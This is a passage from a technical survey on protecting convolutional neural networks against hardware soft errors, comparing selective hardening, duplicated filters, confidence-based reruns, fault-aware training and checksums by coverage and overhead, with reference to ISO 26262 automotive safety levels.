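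The order of the networks changes too. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 look equally vulnerable in software, but in the circuit GoogLeNet is 1.8 times as vulnerable. Even the circuit figures do not show which network will be wrong more often, because they leave out how likely an error is to occur. ResNet-18 needs about six times as many operations per image as MobileNetV2, so if errors are equally likely in every operation, it makes nearly four times as many wrong decisions per image, even though a smaller percentage of its errors cause one.

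If estimates from software bit flips were off by the same factor for every feature map, the ranking of feature maps within a network would still be correct. But the factor varied from 1.6 to 11 between networks, so there is little reason to assume that it is constant within one. The AlexNet test cannot show whether it is, because it never damaged more than one value at a time.

More realistic fault injection now takes little extra time. Tonetto and colleagues simulate only the small block of a layer where the fault occurs and run the rest of the network in software. Their method took 6% longer on average than flipping bits in software. Bolchini and colleagues inject faults into each type of layer on a GPU, record the error patterns, and reproduce them in the whole network. An engineer can use either method to rank the parts of a network by vulnerability on the chip that will run it, but may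 have to repeat the ranking for a different chip.

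## Selective hardening: duplicating only what matters most

Engineers first used selective hardening in general-purpose processors. They strengthened selected logic gates and latches (circuits that hold a bit from one clock cycle to the next), or had software repeat selected instructions. In a convolutional network, they can protect selected feature maps or whole layers, and they can also process only selected images twice.

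### Instructions and pipeline stages

Repeating every instruction in software typically more than doubles a program's running time or memory use. Rehman, Shafique and colleagues (2013), in *Leveraging Variable Function Resilience for Selective Software Reliability on Unreliable Hardware*, instead let the user limit the extra running time and repeated only the instructions where repetition helped most. They chose these instructions by estimating how likely a fault is to hit each one, how likely the error is to disappear before the program's output, and how much time the repetition takes. Multiplications, loads and branches were much more vulnerable than additions and subtractions, because they occupy more of the hardware for longer.

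An error can disappear while the instruction is still running, with probability $p_M$, or in later instructions, with probability $p_{\text{post}}$. The total probability that it does no harm is

$$p_{\text{total}} = p_M + (1-p_M)\,p_{\text{post}}$$

If 40% of the faults disappear inside the instruction and half of the rest disappear later, 70% are harmless. When limited to 50% extra running time, the method made programs 4.84 times as reliable as an earlier software method did.

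*Timing-Fragility-Aware Selective Hardening of RISC-V Soft Processors on SRAM-Based FPGAs* (Darvishi, 2026) applies selective hardening to a soft processor, which is a processor built from the logic of a reprogrammable chip (the name is unrelated to soft errors). Darvishi measured how sensitive each of the processor's five stages was to small signal delays, and copied only the two most sensitive, which execute instructions and access memory.

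| | Additional area | Additional power | Effect on disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages duplicated | 23% | 9% | 82% detected |
| Two stages triplicated | 58% | 22% | 75% corrected, 18% flagged |

Triplicating a whole core typically adds 180% to 250% to its area. Darvishi expected selective triplication to add only 25% to 35%, which was too optimistic because two additional copies should take roughly twice the area of one. The tests disturbed the chip by running it close to its speed limit and varying its voltage and clock, so the detection rates may not hold for particle strikes.

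### Duplicating the most vulnerable filters

Mahmoud and colleagues apply selective hardening to feature maps. The engineer estimates each map's vulnerability and selects maps from most to least vulnerable until their combined share of the network's vulnerability reaches a target such as 90%. The software then duplicates each selected map's filter within the layer.

When the network runs, the layer produces each selected feature map twice and the program compares the two versions. If they differ, the program responds, for example by running the network again. The program drops the copies before the next layer, which expects the original number of input channels. The comparison can run in the background, so the next layer does not have to wait for it.

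Suppose the engineer selects 38 of the example layer's 128 filters. Each filter takes 1,806,336 MACs, so duplicating them adds 68,640,768 MACs, or about 30% of the layer's total. Comparing the outputs takes 38 × 3,136 = 119,168 comparisons, which is negligible next to the MACs.

Like full replication, selective duplication covers rescaling and activation and raises no false alarms in integer arithmetic. The program can compare the finished 8-bit values, so it ignores errors that rounding has already removed. The method misses errors in the stored input because both copies of the computation read it, so it relies on error-correcting memory.

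In tests on seven 8-bit image classifiers, the method needed 62% more MACs on average to reach 90% misclassification coverage. SqueezeNet, a compact network, needed 29% more. MobileNet reached nearly 98% coverage with 64% more MACs. The maps left unduplicated account for about 36% of MobileNet's arithmetic but only about 2% of its vulnerability, so duplicating them too would hardly be worthwhile.

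These overheads may be higher than necessary, because duplicating the most vulnerable maps first does not give the most coverage per additional MAC. A map's vulnerability includes its share of the network's MACs, and duplicating the map adds that same share, so the coverage gained per MAC depends only on the probability that an error in the map changes the decision.

In the earlier made-up network with two feature maps, the 3×3 filter's map is at the top of the list, and duplicating it gives 64% coverage for 90% more MACs. Duplicating the 1×1 filter's map gives 36% coverage for only 10% more MACs. An engineer with a limited compute budget should therefore sort the maps by the probability of propagation. Within a single layer, this gives the same order as the list, because every filter takes the same number of MACs.

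### Rerunning only uncertain results

Because vulnerability also varies with the image, Mahmoud and colleagues developed a second method that repeats the whole run for vulnerable images. A small error can change the decision if the network gives "car" a probability of 48% and "truck" 45%, but only a large error can if it gives them 83% and 11%. After each image, the program subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest. If the difference is below a threshold, it runs the network again and compares the two results.

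To choose the threshold, the team injected 1,000 random bit flips into the processing of each image that the network classified correctly, for a total of 184 million across the seven networks. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. On average, 11.9% of the injected errors changed the decision when the gap was below 0.01, compared with less than 1% across all images.

They also tried using the highest probability alone, which worked less well:

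| | Highest probability | Gap between the two highest |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the number of changed decisions, AlexNet | −0.87 | −0.93 |
| Average overhead for 90% coverage | 31% | 17% |
| Overhead for 90% coverage, ResNet-50 | 18% | 9% |

The overhead is the share of images that the network processes twice. More accurate networks are uncertain less often, so ResNet-50 needs fewer reruns than AlexNet. If the images differ strongly from those used in training, the network may be uncertain about nearly all of them, and the overhead then approaches 100%. For this case, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar images and temporarily switching to duplicated filters.

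A system that has to respond before the next camera image arrives must reserve time to rerun every image, even if reruns are rare. Selective reruns save energy here but do not raise the frame rate that the manufacturer can guarantee. The second run could use a smaller version of the network to save time, but the two results would then only be similar, so the check would have to tolerate small differences.

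### Errors that make the network confident

Mahmoud and colleagues used the probabilities from a fault-free run of each image to show that confidence predicts vulnerability. In operation, the program has only the probabilities from the run it has just finished, which an error may already have changed. The paper does not state which set of probabilities the coverage figures are based on.

Suppose the threshold for a rerun is 0.2, and a fault-free run gives "car" a probability of 0.45 and "truck" 0.40. The gap of 0.05 is below the threshold, so this image would count as protected. If an error changes the probabilities to 0.10 for "car" and 0.80 for "truck", the gap becomes 0.70 and the program accepts "truck" without a rerun. If the published coverage was computed from fault-free probabilities, it includes this error as caught, although the deployed check would miss it.

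An error can also shrink a gap that was far above the threshold. For example, a fault-free run might give "car" 83% and "truck" 11%, and an error might change this to 43% and 46%. The gap is now only 0.03, so the program reruns the network. The true coverage could therefore be higher or lower than the published figures.

Large errors are the main concern because they can make the wrong class look certain. An error just strong enough to change the decision leaves the two classes close together, so the check catches it. The 8-bit format limits how far a single output value can be wrong, which probably kept many of the injected errors small. Faults that damage a whole block of outputs, which the neutron beams often caused on GPUs, may be more likely to produce a confident wrong answer. An engineer can test this for a particular network by injecting such errors and applying the threshold to the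 corrupted probabilities.

### Combining reruns with duplicated filters

Mahmoud and colleagues combine duplicated filters, which protect the selected feature maps on every image, with reruns, which protect all feature maps but only on uncertain images. They first choose a threshold for rerunning an image and list the harmful errors that reruns would miss. They then rank the feature maps by these errors only, and duplicate enough filters to catch them. They repeat this for other thresholds and choose the one with the lowest total overhead.

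With a threshold of 0, the network never reruns, so duplicated filters provide all the protection. With a threshold of 1, every image runs twice and no filters need copies. A threshold between these extremes gave the lowest overhead for all seven networks. Combining the two methods caught every harmful error in the experiment with 48% more MACs on average, and 21% more for ResNet-50. Either method alone needed nearly 100% more.

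On 10,000 images not used to choose the threshold and the filters, the combination caught 99.78% of the harmful errors, again for about 48% more MACs. About one harmful error in 450 escaped, probably because the engineer cannot identify every vulnerable feature map from a limited number of injections. ResNet-50 had about 1,100 injections per map on average. If one error in 2,000 is harmful in a certain map, more than half of samples of that size would contain no harmful error, and the map would look safe.

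Both coverage figures apply to single bit flips in single output values. The uncertainty about the probabilities also affects the combination of reruns and duplication, because the engineer chooses which filters to duplicate based on the errors that reruns would miss. If the engineer identifies those errors using fault-free probabilities, the list will omit errors that turn an uncertain image into a confident wrong answer, and the duplicated filters may not cover them.

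### Running time and the missing reruns

Mahmoud and colleagues measured an average runtime overhead of 1.6% on the GPU and 7.7% on the CPU of a Jetson AGX Xavier processing one image at a time. These figures include the duplicated filters of the combined method but not the reruns. For ResNet-50, the abstract reports 20.8% additional MACs and a runtime overhead of 4.6%, but only the MAC figure includes the reruns.

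Each rerun takes as long as the original run. Rerunning one image in ten raises the average running time by at least 10%, however much spare capacity the GPU has. The true overhead of the combined method is therefore higher than 1.6%, but the published measurements do not show by how much.

The 1.6% overhead also isn't evidence that duplicating filters is fast in general, because the combination needs fewer copies than duplication alone. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the low overhead to idle hardware that could do the extra work. Other layers may not leave hardware idle. Hari and colleagues found that just eight extra filters could double a layer's running time if they started a new tile.

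### Averaging two copies

In *FT-DeepNets*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2022) duplicate selected filters and average the two copies, rather than comparing them and repeating the work after a mismatch. If an error sets a weight of 4 to zero in one copy, the average is 2, so the error is half as large. One version averages the weights and then runs a single convolution. The other runs a convolution with each copy and averages the two feature maps, which also reduces errors in the maps themselves.

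They tested two object detectors and duplicated half of the filters in the layers that extract features from the image. The running times, in milliseconds per image, were:

| | Unprotected | Averaged weights | Averaged feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-VGG, desktop GPU | 31.4 | 32.0 | 60.4 |
| SSD-VGG, Jetson Xavier | 106.1 | 104.8 | 181.0 |
| SSD-MobileNet, desktop GPU | 7.5 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| SSD-MobileNet, Jetson Xavier | 36.7 | 37.0 | 51.4 |

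Averaging feature maps increased the running time by 40% to 92%, although it duplicated only half of the filters. The program computes the second set of maps separately, then reads both sets again to average them. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided the separate computation by adding the copies to the same convolution. The difference between the two studies shows that the share of duplicated filters is a poor predictor of running time.

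Baek and colleagues also tested a detector for thermal cameras in self-driving cars. Setting 1% of the weights and 1% of the feature-map values to zero lowered its mean average precision, a standard score between 0 and 1, from 0.49 to 0.26. With half of the filters duplicated, the score recovered to 0.37 with averaged feature maps and 0.36 with averaged weights, but the speed fell from 119 images a second to 69 and 100 respectively.

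Both versions recovered less than half of the lost precision. The experiment used a far higher error rate than a particle strike normally causes, and it covered only errors that set values to zero. A flipped high bit can produce a much larger error, which may still be harmful when halved.

### Triplicating layers in programmable chips

Voting among three copies is particularly useful on reprogrammable chips. If a configuration bit flips, the vote still gives the right result, whereas rerunning the computation on the damaged circuit would repeat the error.

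Libano, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Hardening for Neural Networks in FPGAs*, triplicated only the most vulnerable layers of two very small networks. One has 19 weights and classifies iris flowers from their measurements. The other is a convolutional network with 1,848 weights that recognises handwritten digits. To rank the layers by vulnerability, they placed each layer in its own region of the chip and flipped that region's configuration bits. They tested every bit for the flower network and made about 13 million random flips for the digit network.

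In the flower network, errors that changed only an output value were about four times as common as errors that changed the decision. Faults in the hidden layer did more harm than faults in the output layer, so the team triplicated the hidden layer. In the digit network, the final fully connected layer was the most vulnerable. The low overhead of protecting such a layer is weak evidence about the overhead for large convolutional layers, which account for most of the arithmetic in bigger networks.

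The team then exposed the chips to neutron beams for about 40 hours with the flower network and 20 hours with the digit network, equivalent to roughly 1.5 million and 2.5 million years of natural radiation. For the flower network, selective triplication reduced the error rate by 64%, and triplicating the whole network reduced it by 85%. Moving the voter from the programmable logic to the chip's built-in processor raised the reduction from full triplication only to 85.6%, so the voter was probably not the main source of the remaining errors.

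Libano and colleagues report that selective triplication masked 68% of the faults in one network with 45% more area, and 40% in the other with only 8% more area. The second result is efficient, but it left 60% of the faults unmasked. A design that has to withstand 99% of faults would need much more protection.

Engineers can also triplicate smaller parts. *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2022) selects individual neurons, which in a convolutional layer correspond to single output values. This choice is more precise, but which values matter most may change when an object moves in the image.

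*Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) tested fine-grained triplication against four other software methods on five networks. Limiting the range of the activations worked best, and the two leading range-limiting methods added at most 3.5% and 7.5% to the running time. Results depended strongly on the type of error. With a method that replaces the activation function with a variant that limits large values, ResNet-18 lost at most 13% of its accuracy after single bit flips in the weights, but more than 35% when the injected errors imitated a faulty GPU core. A method that performs best in tests with single bit flips may therefore be a poor choice for real hardware.

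### Training networks to tolerate errors

Fault-aware training makes the network less sensitive to errors, so less of it needs to be duplicated. During training, the software deliberately corrupts weights or intermediate values, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. After training, the network runs at its normal speed.

Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022) combined training with changes to the network's design, including limits on the activations, and presented this as an alternative to replication, selective hardening and checksums. In a test on small photographs from ten classes, the share of harmful corruptions fell from 37.4% to 3.7%. Accuracy without faults fell from 92.2% to 91.3%, and the running time did not change.

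At natural error rates, the small loss of accuracy would cause far more wrong answers than soft errors would. Google's processor in low orbit would silently corrupt an estimated one image in 360 million, while a loss of 0.9 percentage points would add about 3.3 million wrong answers over the same number of images. At such rates, training of this kind is worthwhile only if it does not reduce accuracy, or if hardware errors lead to much more dangerous mistakes than ordinary misclassifications. It makes more sense for chips that run at very low voltage, where errors are frequent.

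Training also doesn't detect errors that get through, so a system that has to switch to a safe state after a fault still needs a check. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided retraining because it takes a lot of computation and because companies often keep their models and training data secret. Tedeschi and colleagues add that training cannot fully compensate for errors in the high bits. Retraining also changes the weights, so the engineer has to rank the feature maps again before duplicating any.

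*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) combines training with repairs made while the network runs. Training pushes each row of weights towards a smooth pattern that a few numbers can describe. A flipped high bit stands out from this pattern, and the program estimates the correct weight from the undamaged ones. Training blanks out whole blocks of weights or reverses their signs, while the test flips bits, to avoid tailoring the network to the test.

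One study measured how long the stored weights could go without a refresh from a clean copy before the prediction error rose by 5%. Its method roughly doubled this time compared with an unprotected network, while a standard error-correcting code extended it by a factor of 1.6. But the networks tested were small, had no convolutional layers and predicted numbers rather than classes. The tests flipped bits only in stored weights and biases, so they do not show how well the method handles errors in the arithmetic.

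### Accelerators that protect selected circuits

Software can copy a filter but not the controller that runs both copies. Safe-NEureka triplicates that controller in hardware. Tedeschi and colleagues describe several other designs that protect only some circuits. One, by Li and colleagues, strengthens the latches that fault injection has shown to be the most sensitive in a neural network chip, which is one of the original uses of selective hardening. Aphelios, by Sun and colleagues, duplicates critical control logic and adds a second, smaller array of multipliers. A sorting circuit finds the most significant outputs while the network runs, and the small array recalculates only those. If the circuit sorts the finished outputs, an error that makes an important output small could keep it from being recalculated.

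Designers can also run the more sensitive calculations on more reliable hardware instead of duplicating them. Schorn and colleagues estimate how sensitive each output value is, then assign the critical ones to protected processing elements and the others to less reliable ones. Choi and colleagues assign the most sensitive weights to the most robust multipliers on chips that run at low voltage, where some multipliers make more errors than others. Both methods require hardware whose units differ in reliability and software that can control where each calculation runs.

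Selective hardening can protect individual bits, but the highest bits are not always the most sensitive. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* cites PrioriFI, a study of small quantized networks in which flipping the higher bit did no more damage than flipping the lower one for a large share of the pairs compared. Later steps such as activation functions can remove a large error and let a smaller one through. Triplicating only the highest bits of each weight may therefore protect the wrong ones, so engineers have to measure the bits' sensitivity instead.

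RePAIR, a platform by Cora, Vacca and colleagues for aircraft and spacecraft, lets software choose between two modes for its multiplier array. The plain mode has no overhead. The checked mode verifies each matrix product with a checksum, which adds three clock cycles, or 10% to a 30-cycle product and 1% to a 300-cycle one. The platform can also test the array for permanent faults while a network is running, which neither a duplicated filter nor a rerun on the same circuits can do reliably.

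## Cost and coverage on equal terms

Checksums and selective hardening both have published coverage figures of 90% or more, but the percentages measure different things. For a checksum, coverage usually means the share of corrupted layer outputs that the check flags (detection coverage). For selective hardening, it means the share of errors that the protection catches, counting only errors that would have changed the network's decision (misclassification coverage). Overheads are also hard to compare, because some researchers count multiply-accumulate operations and others measure time, chip area or energy.

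### What 90% coverage means

Suppose 10,000 soft errors strike the example layer. In 9,000 cases the layer's output is still correct. The other 1,000 errors corrupt it, but only 10 of them change the network's decision.

A checksum with 90% detection coverage flags 900 of the 1,000 corrupted outputs and misses 100. If it misses errors that change a decision as often as those that don't, 1 of the 10 that do gets through. The result could be better, because a check on floating-point numbers mostly misses small errors, which rarely change a decision. In the worst case, all 10 errors that change a decision are among the 100 it misses, and the misclassification coverage is zero.

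Selective hardening with 90% misclassification coverage catches 9 of the 10 changed decisions. It may miss all of the other 990 corrupted outputs, which would make its detection coverage 0.9%. Missing those 990 does no harm if the system needs only the top-ranked class, but it can matter if the system also uses the exact output values, for example to estimate the distance to an object.

Some papers measure protection differently. *RedMulE-FT* (2025) describes a matrix multiplication circuit that combines duplication with error-detecting codes. It reports that protecting the data path makes the circuit 11 times more fault tolerant and adds 2.3% to its area. If that means one eleventh as many failures, the protection prevents 91% of them. The checksums in *FT-Transformer* caught 92.5% of errors at a rate of one bit flip per 10 million bits, compared with 48% for older checksums. The 92.5% figure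 applies only at that error rate, because more frequent errors are more likely to cancel each other within one check.

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, train a small second network to recognise implausible patterns in the class scores of the main one. For ResNet-50, the second network caught 92.3% of the wrong decisions caused by bit flips in stored weights and biases, and raised false alarms for 3.8% of correct results. But the training and test data left out the roughly 19% of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong even without bit flips, and the second network may raise many more alarms on those.

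### Overhead in time, area and energy

The overhead of Safe-NEureka's redundant mode depends heavily on the metric and the baseline. Compared with the original accelerator, it uses 11% more power, 91% more time and 111% more energy, and the chip area is 15% larger. Compared with Safe-NEureka's own fast mode, it uses 3% more power, 82% more time and 88% more energy.

Area on reprogrammable chips is measured in several units. According to Tedeschi and colleagues, Libano's selective triplication of the flower network used 56% more of the chip's general logic, 6% more of its storage elements and 200% more of its built-in multipliers. In a design that runs out of multipliers first, selective triplication would therefore be as hard to fit as full triplication. Aphelios, which duplicates only some of its circuits, adds 31% to the area and 33% to the energy, but only 11% to the running time.

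The second network in *ESupNNet* adds 0.86% to the number of stored parameters but less than 0.01% to the number of MACs, because ResNet-50 uses each weight many times per image while the second network uses each of its weights once. But if every alarm triggers a rerun, the false alarms alone add at least 3.8% to the average running time.

Batch size and chip also affect the measured overhead. Kosaian and Rashmi calculate that Facebook's recommendation model DLRM performs 7 operations per byte moved when it handles one request at a time, and 70 to 109 when it handles 256. A checksum that mainly moves data therefore has a much lower measured overhead in tests with large batches. Its measured overhead is also lower on older GPUs, whose memory is faster relative to their arithmetic.

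Relative savings can also mislead. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) cites a 43% reduction in overhead for the approximate checksums of Xue and colleagues. If an ordinary checksum adds 10% to the running time, the approximate one adds 5.7%, which reduces the total time by only about 4%.

### The methods side by side

The following table compares four methods on the example layer and the 10,000 soft errors above, assuming each is a single error in the arithmetic. For duplicated filters, it assumes that the 38 most vulnerable of the 128 filters account for 76% of the layer's vulnerability, which is roughly what Mahmoud and colleagues found for the top third of feature maps in whole networks. For reruns, it uses their average of 17% of images rerun to reach 90% coverage.

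| | Additional MACs | Other additional operations | Corrupted outputs caught, of 1,000 | Changed decisions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replication, two copies | 231,211,008 (100%) | 401,408 comparisons | 1,000 | 10 |
| Combined checksum | 576 | 2.2 million additions (1%) | 1,000 | 10 |
| 38 filters duplicated | 68,640,768 (30%) | 119,168 comparisons | about 300 | 7 or 8 |
| 17% of images rerun | 39 million on average (17%) | almost none | at most 170 | 9 |

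The combined checksum does best here because the table counts operations and covers only the arithmetic of one large layer. Duplicated filters and reruns also protect the rescaling and activation steps, which the checksum does not.

The best common scale for whole networks is throughput relative to running everything twice. A method that adds a fraction $h$ to the running time has a relative throughput of $2/(1+h)$.

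| | Published overhead | Coverage | Throughput relative to running twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replication | 100% | all differences between the copies | 1.0 |
| Combined checksum | 6% to 23% running time | every corrupted convolution output in a small beam test | 1.6 to 1.9 |
| Duplicated feature maps | 62% more MACs | 90% of changed decisions | 1.2 |
| Selective reruns | 17% of images | 90% of changed decisions | 1.7 on average |
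| Reruns and duplicated feature maps | 48% more MACs | 99.78% of changed decisions | 1.4 |

The three selective methods can be compared with one another because Mahmoud and colleagues tested them on the same seven networks with the same kind of error. Their throughput figures assume that running time grows in proportion to MACs, which can overestimate or underestimate the actual time. The checksum's throughput comes from GPU timings, so it is only roughly comparable with those figures.

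The checksum's running-time overhead of 6% to 23% is not comparable with the 1.6% that Mahmoud and colleagues measured for their combination. Both were measured on a Jetson AGX Xavier, but the 1.6% excludes reruns, the batch sizes were two and one, and ResNet-50 was the only network in both tests. Zhao and colleagues report an overhead of under 8% for their checksums, but they used ordinary processors with 64 images per batch, so their figure can't be used to estimate the overhead on a GPU that handles one image at a time.

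Coverage figures are comparable only if they were measured with similar errors. The 90% and 99.78% figures apply to single bit flips, while a beam test includes errors that damage many outputs at once.

### Checksums for convolutions, duplication for the rest

A checksum protects only the linear steps of a network, so Hari and colleagues propose using checksums for the convolutions and fully connected layers and running everything else twice. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the remaining operations make up less than 1.4% of the total. They are mainly activations, plus two pooling layers that account for less than 0.3%.

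Hari and colleagues estimate that checksums give at least 1.6 times the throughput of full duplication. Their highest overhead, 23%, gives a ratio of 2/1.23, or 1.63. Adding another 1.4% for the duplicated steps lowers it to 2/1.244, or 1.61. The true ratio could be lower, because 1.4% is these steps' share of operations, and they move a lot of data per operation. If they took 5% of the running time, the ratio would be 1.56.

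On a microcontroller, the small steps are a much larger part of the problem. Sharif and colleagues tested several methods on one simulated processor, using standard benchmark networks for tiny devices. They ran each version of a network 200,000 times, flipping one random bit in a processor register each time, and compared the output with the correct one. They measured overhead as additional instructions.

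The combined checksum alone increased the instruction count of the ordinary convolutional layers by 3.4% to 4.7% and caught 89% to 93% of the errors that would have corrupted the network's output. All the errors it missed came from the steps after the convolution, such as adding the bias, rescaling and clipping. Protecting those steps too raised coverage to at least 99.7% but increased the total overhead to between 10% and 18%. Protecting them therefore took more instructions than protecting the convolution itself, even though they seem negligible on a GPU.

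Part of the reason is that a microcontroller runs one thread, so it cannot do the duplicate work in parallel. Many layers in these networks also use 1×1 filters, which need few MACs per output value, but every output value still goes through the same final steps.

Duplicating every instruction was much slower, adding 152% to the instruction count of the depthwise layers. The adapted checksum with protected final steps added 56% to 61% and left almost as few errors. For a network of fully connected layers, conventional matrix checksums with duplicated instructions added 136%, while the simplified checksum with protected final steps added 10.5%.

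Sharif and colleagues also tested a selective version. A single wrong output value rarely changes a decision, so this version drops the protections that guard only individual values. It keeps those for layer settings, such as a constant that the program adds to every output, where one error can spoil the whole layer. Because the team counted both corrupted outputs and changed decisions, both kinds of coverage can be calculated from the same runs:

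| | Additional instructions, full | Additional instructions, selective | Corrupted outputs caught, full | Corrupted outputs caught, selective | Changed decisions caught, full | Changed decisions caught, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken keywords | 23.5% | 11.3% | 99.8% | 93.0% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
| Visual recognition | 24.6% | 12.6% | 98.7% | 93.1% | 99.84% | 99.83% |
| ResNet image classifier | 14.4% | 5.9% | 99.8% | 94.5% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

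The selective version misses 5% to 7% of corrupted outputs but almost no changed decisions, and it has about half the overhead or less. The differences in the last two columns are meaningless because they come from roughly two to seven wrong decisions in 200,000 runs. The estimate of well over 99% coverage is still reliable, because the unprotected networks made thousands of wrong decisions.

Without protection, between one in six and one in three corrupted outputs changed the decision, far more than the 1 in 100 in the example. This is probably because many flips hit memory addresses and loop counters, where an error can ruin a whole layer. The ratio between the two kinds of coverage therefore depends strongly on where the errors occur, so one can't be converted into the other with a fixed factor.

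Sharif and colleagues also corrected for exposure time. A program that runs 20% longer is exposed to 20% more soft errors, so they multiplied each error rate by the relative running time. Many studies leave this out. Safe-NEureka's redundant mode had 96% fewer faulty runs, but it takes 1.9 times as long as the original accelerator, so the same correction would lower the reduction to about 92%.

### Checksums on the vulnerable parts only

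Mahmoud and colleagues point out that checksums could replace duplicated filters as protection for the selected feature maps. In the example layer, duplicating 38 filters adds 30% to the MACs, while a single checksum filter for those 38 would add 0.78%.

A combined checksum for the 38 selected filters adds 0.78% overhead, but one for all 128 would add the same, so selecting filters saves almost nothing. Both need the same window sums. The smaller checksum only adds up fewer outputs, which reduces its total from 2.2 million operations to 1.9 million.

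Leaving out whole layers can save much more. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network spends 80% of its time on 3×3 layers, where the check adds 5%, and 20% on 1×1 layers, where it adds 40%. Checking everything adds 4% + 8% = 12% to the running time. If only 10% of the vulnerability is in the 1×1 layers, checking just the 3×3 layers adds 4% and gives 90% misclassification coverage. Real networks may benefit less. The vulnerable maps of ResNet-50 were spread over many layers, and the most sensitive layer of MobileNetV2 was a 1×1 convolution.

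### What counts towards the road-vehicle standard

ISO (2018) sets separate tests for random hardware faults in its road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262. One test, the single-point fault metric, is a percentage:

$$1-\frac{\text{rate of dangerous faults that no mechanism controls}}{\text{rate of all faults in safety-related hardware}}$$

The other limits the rate of dangerous failures itself, in FIT. According to Infineon, meeting this limit is one of two accepted ways to show that the remaining risk is low enough. The alternative is to assess each possible cause of failure separately.

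Hari and colleagues quote the percentages from the 2011 edition, and the 2018 edition keeps them. The FIT limits come from In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*. The last column shows how many of the potentially dangerous faults a check must catch if half of all faults are harmless.

| Safety level | Single-point fault metric | Limit on dangerous failures | Coverage needed if half of all faults are harmless |
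|---|---|---|---|
| D (strictest) | 99% | 10 FIT, required | 98% |
| C | 97% | 100 FIT, required | 94% |
| B | 90% | 100 FIT, recommended | 80% |

A chip can meet the limit on its rate of dangerous faults but miss the required percentage of faults that are harmless or controlled. Texas Instruments (2021) calculated that a network interface chip for cars had 19.08 FIT of safety-related faults, of which 3.67 FIT were dangerous and uncontrolled. That is well within the 10 FIT allowed at level D, but it leaves only 81% harmless or controlled, which is too low even for level B.

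The percentage depends heavily on which faults count as harmless. By default, Texas Instruments treats half of the temporary faults in digital logic and on-chip memory as harmless, and none of the permanent ones. On that assumption, the unprotected example layer would score 50%. It would score 90% if every corrupted layer output counted as dangerous, and 99.9% if only changed decisions did. A manufacturer could therefore reach the level D percentage for soft errors without any protection by persuading an assessor that errors that don't change a decision are harmless. Experiments that flip bits in software would be weak evidence for that on their own.

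The object detector YOLO had silent corruption rates of 38 and 96 FIT on two Nvidia processors. Getting below the 10 FIT limit would require coverage of 74% and 90%. But the limit applies to the whole safety function, including sensors and brakes, so the processor can use only part of it. If the processor's share were 1 FIT, the required coverage would be 97% and 99%.

Both tests include permanent faults. *Oobleck* (2025) notes that repeating work on the same hardware does not help with these, so reruns and duplicated filters can be credited only with covering soft errors. A checksum usually also detects permanent faults in the multipliers, because the faulty circuit is unlikely to change both sides of the comparison by the same amount.

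Checking only the convolutions is not enough to protect a whole chip. If more than 1% of all faults are dangerous and occur outside the checked arithmetic, even a perfect checksum cannot reach 99% coverage. In the microcontroller tests, most undetected errors came from unprotected firmware around the network.

A fair comparison also counts faults in the checking circuits. According to *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, a fault in the active part of a protection mechanism can cause a dangerous failure directly, while a fault in its passive part does so only together with a second fault. A voter that passes on results would be an active part, and a comparator that only checks them would be a passive one. If a faulty comparator always reports a match, the fault goes unnoticed until another error occurs. ISO 26262 uses a separate percentage for such latent faults.

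Only some parts of a car have to meet level D. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) assigns level B to the software that interprets camera and sensor data, and level D to braking and steering. A checksum combined with duplication of the remaining steps is a plausible way to meet the 90% target for soft errors in a camera network. Selective hardening could also contribute, but only with good evidence that the errors it ignores are harmless. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where a fault-free network fails to recognise an object.

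### Where replication is still the better choice

Replication is better when the alternative takes just as much work. Mahmoud and colleagues recommend it wherever their combination of reruns and duplicated filters would more than double the work, which happens if the threshold for reruns is badly chosen. The matrix library FT-BLAS uses checksums only for products of two matrices, and replication for operations on vectors. A product of two vectors needs only one multiplication for each pair of numbers, so a checksum has no large block of work to summarise.

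Replication is slow for large matrix products on GPUs. Kosaian and Rashmi tried running every multiplication twice within the same thread, adding the second set of results into four registers to save space. Both copies used the same loaded data, so replication added no memory traffic. It still added more than 70% to the running time for the two largest matrices they tested, because the multipliers were already busy. Even for small matrices, where the multipliers had spare capacity, their thread-level checksum was almost always faster.

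Replication also requires no analysis of the network. Tedeschi and colleagues criticise selective triplication because it depends on an analysis of one network. This matters for cars that receive software updates, because new weights can change which feature maps are vulnerable. Andreasyan and colleagues list fault injection and coverage analysis among the main costs of certification, and expect manufacturers to produce new evidence after every update. A duplicated processor uses more silicon, but the evidence for its coverage of hardware faults does not depend on the weights.

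Systems that cannot tolerate false alarms may also prefer replication. If a floating-point checksum reports errors too often on healthy hardware, Hari and colleagues suggest switching to duplication, even though it halves throughput.

Manufacturers still choose replication for the processors that control brakes and steering. Andes Technology announced in 2025 that its D45-SE processor, which runs two cores in lockstep and protects its memory with error-correcting codes, had achieved level D certification. Braking and steering programs are small and full of branches, so they have few large linear calculations that a checksum could verify. A second core is also a small part of the car's total computing hardware.
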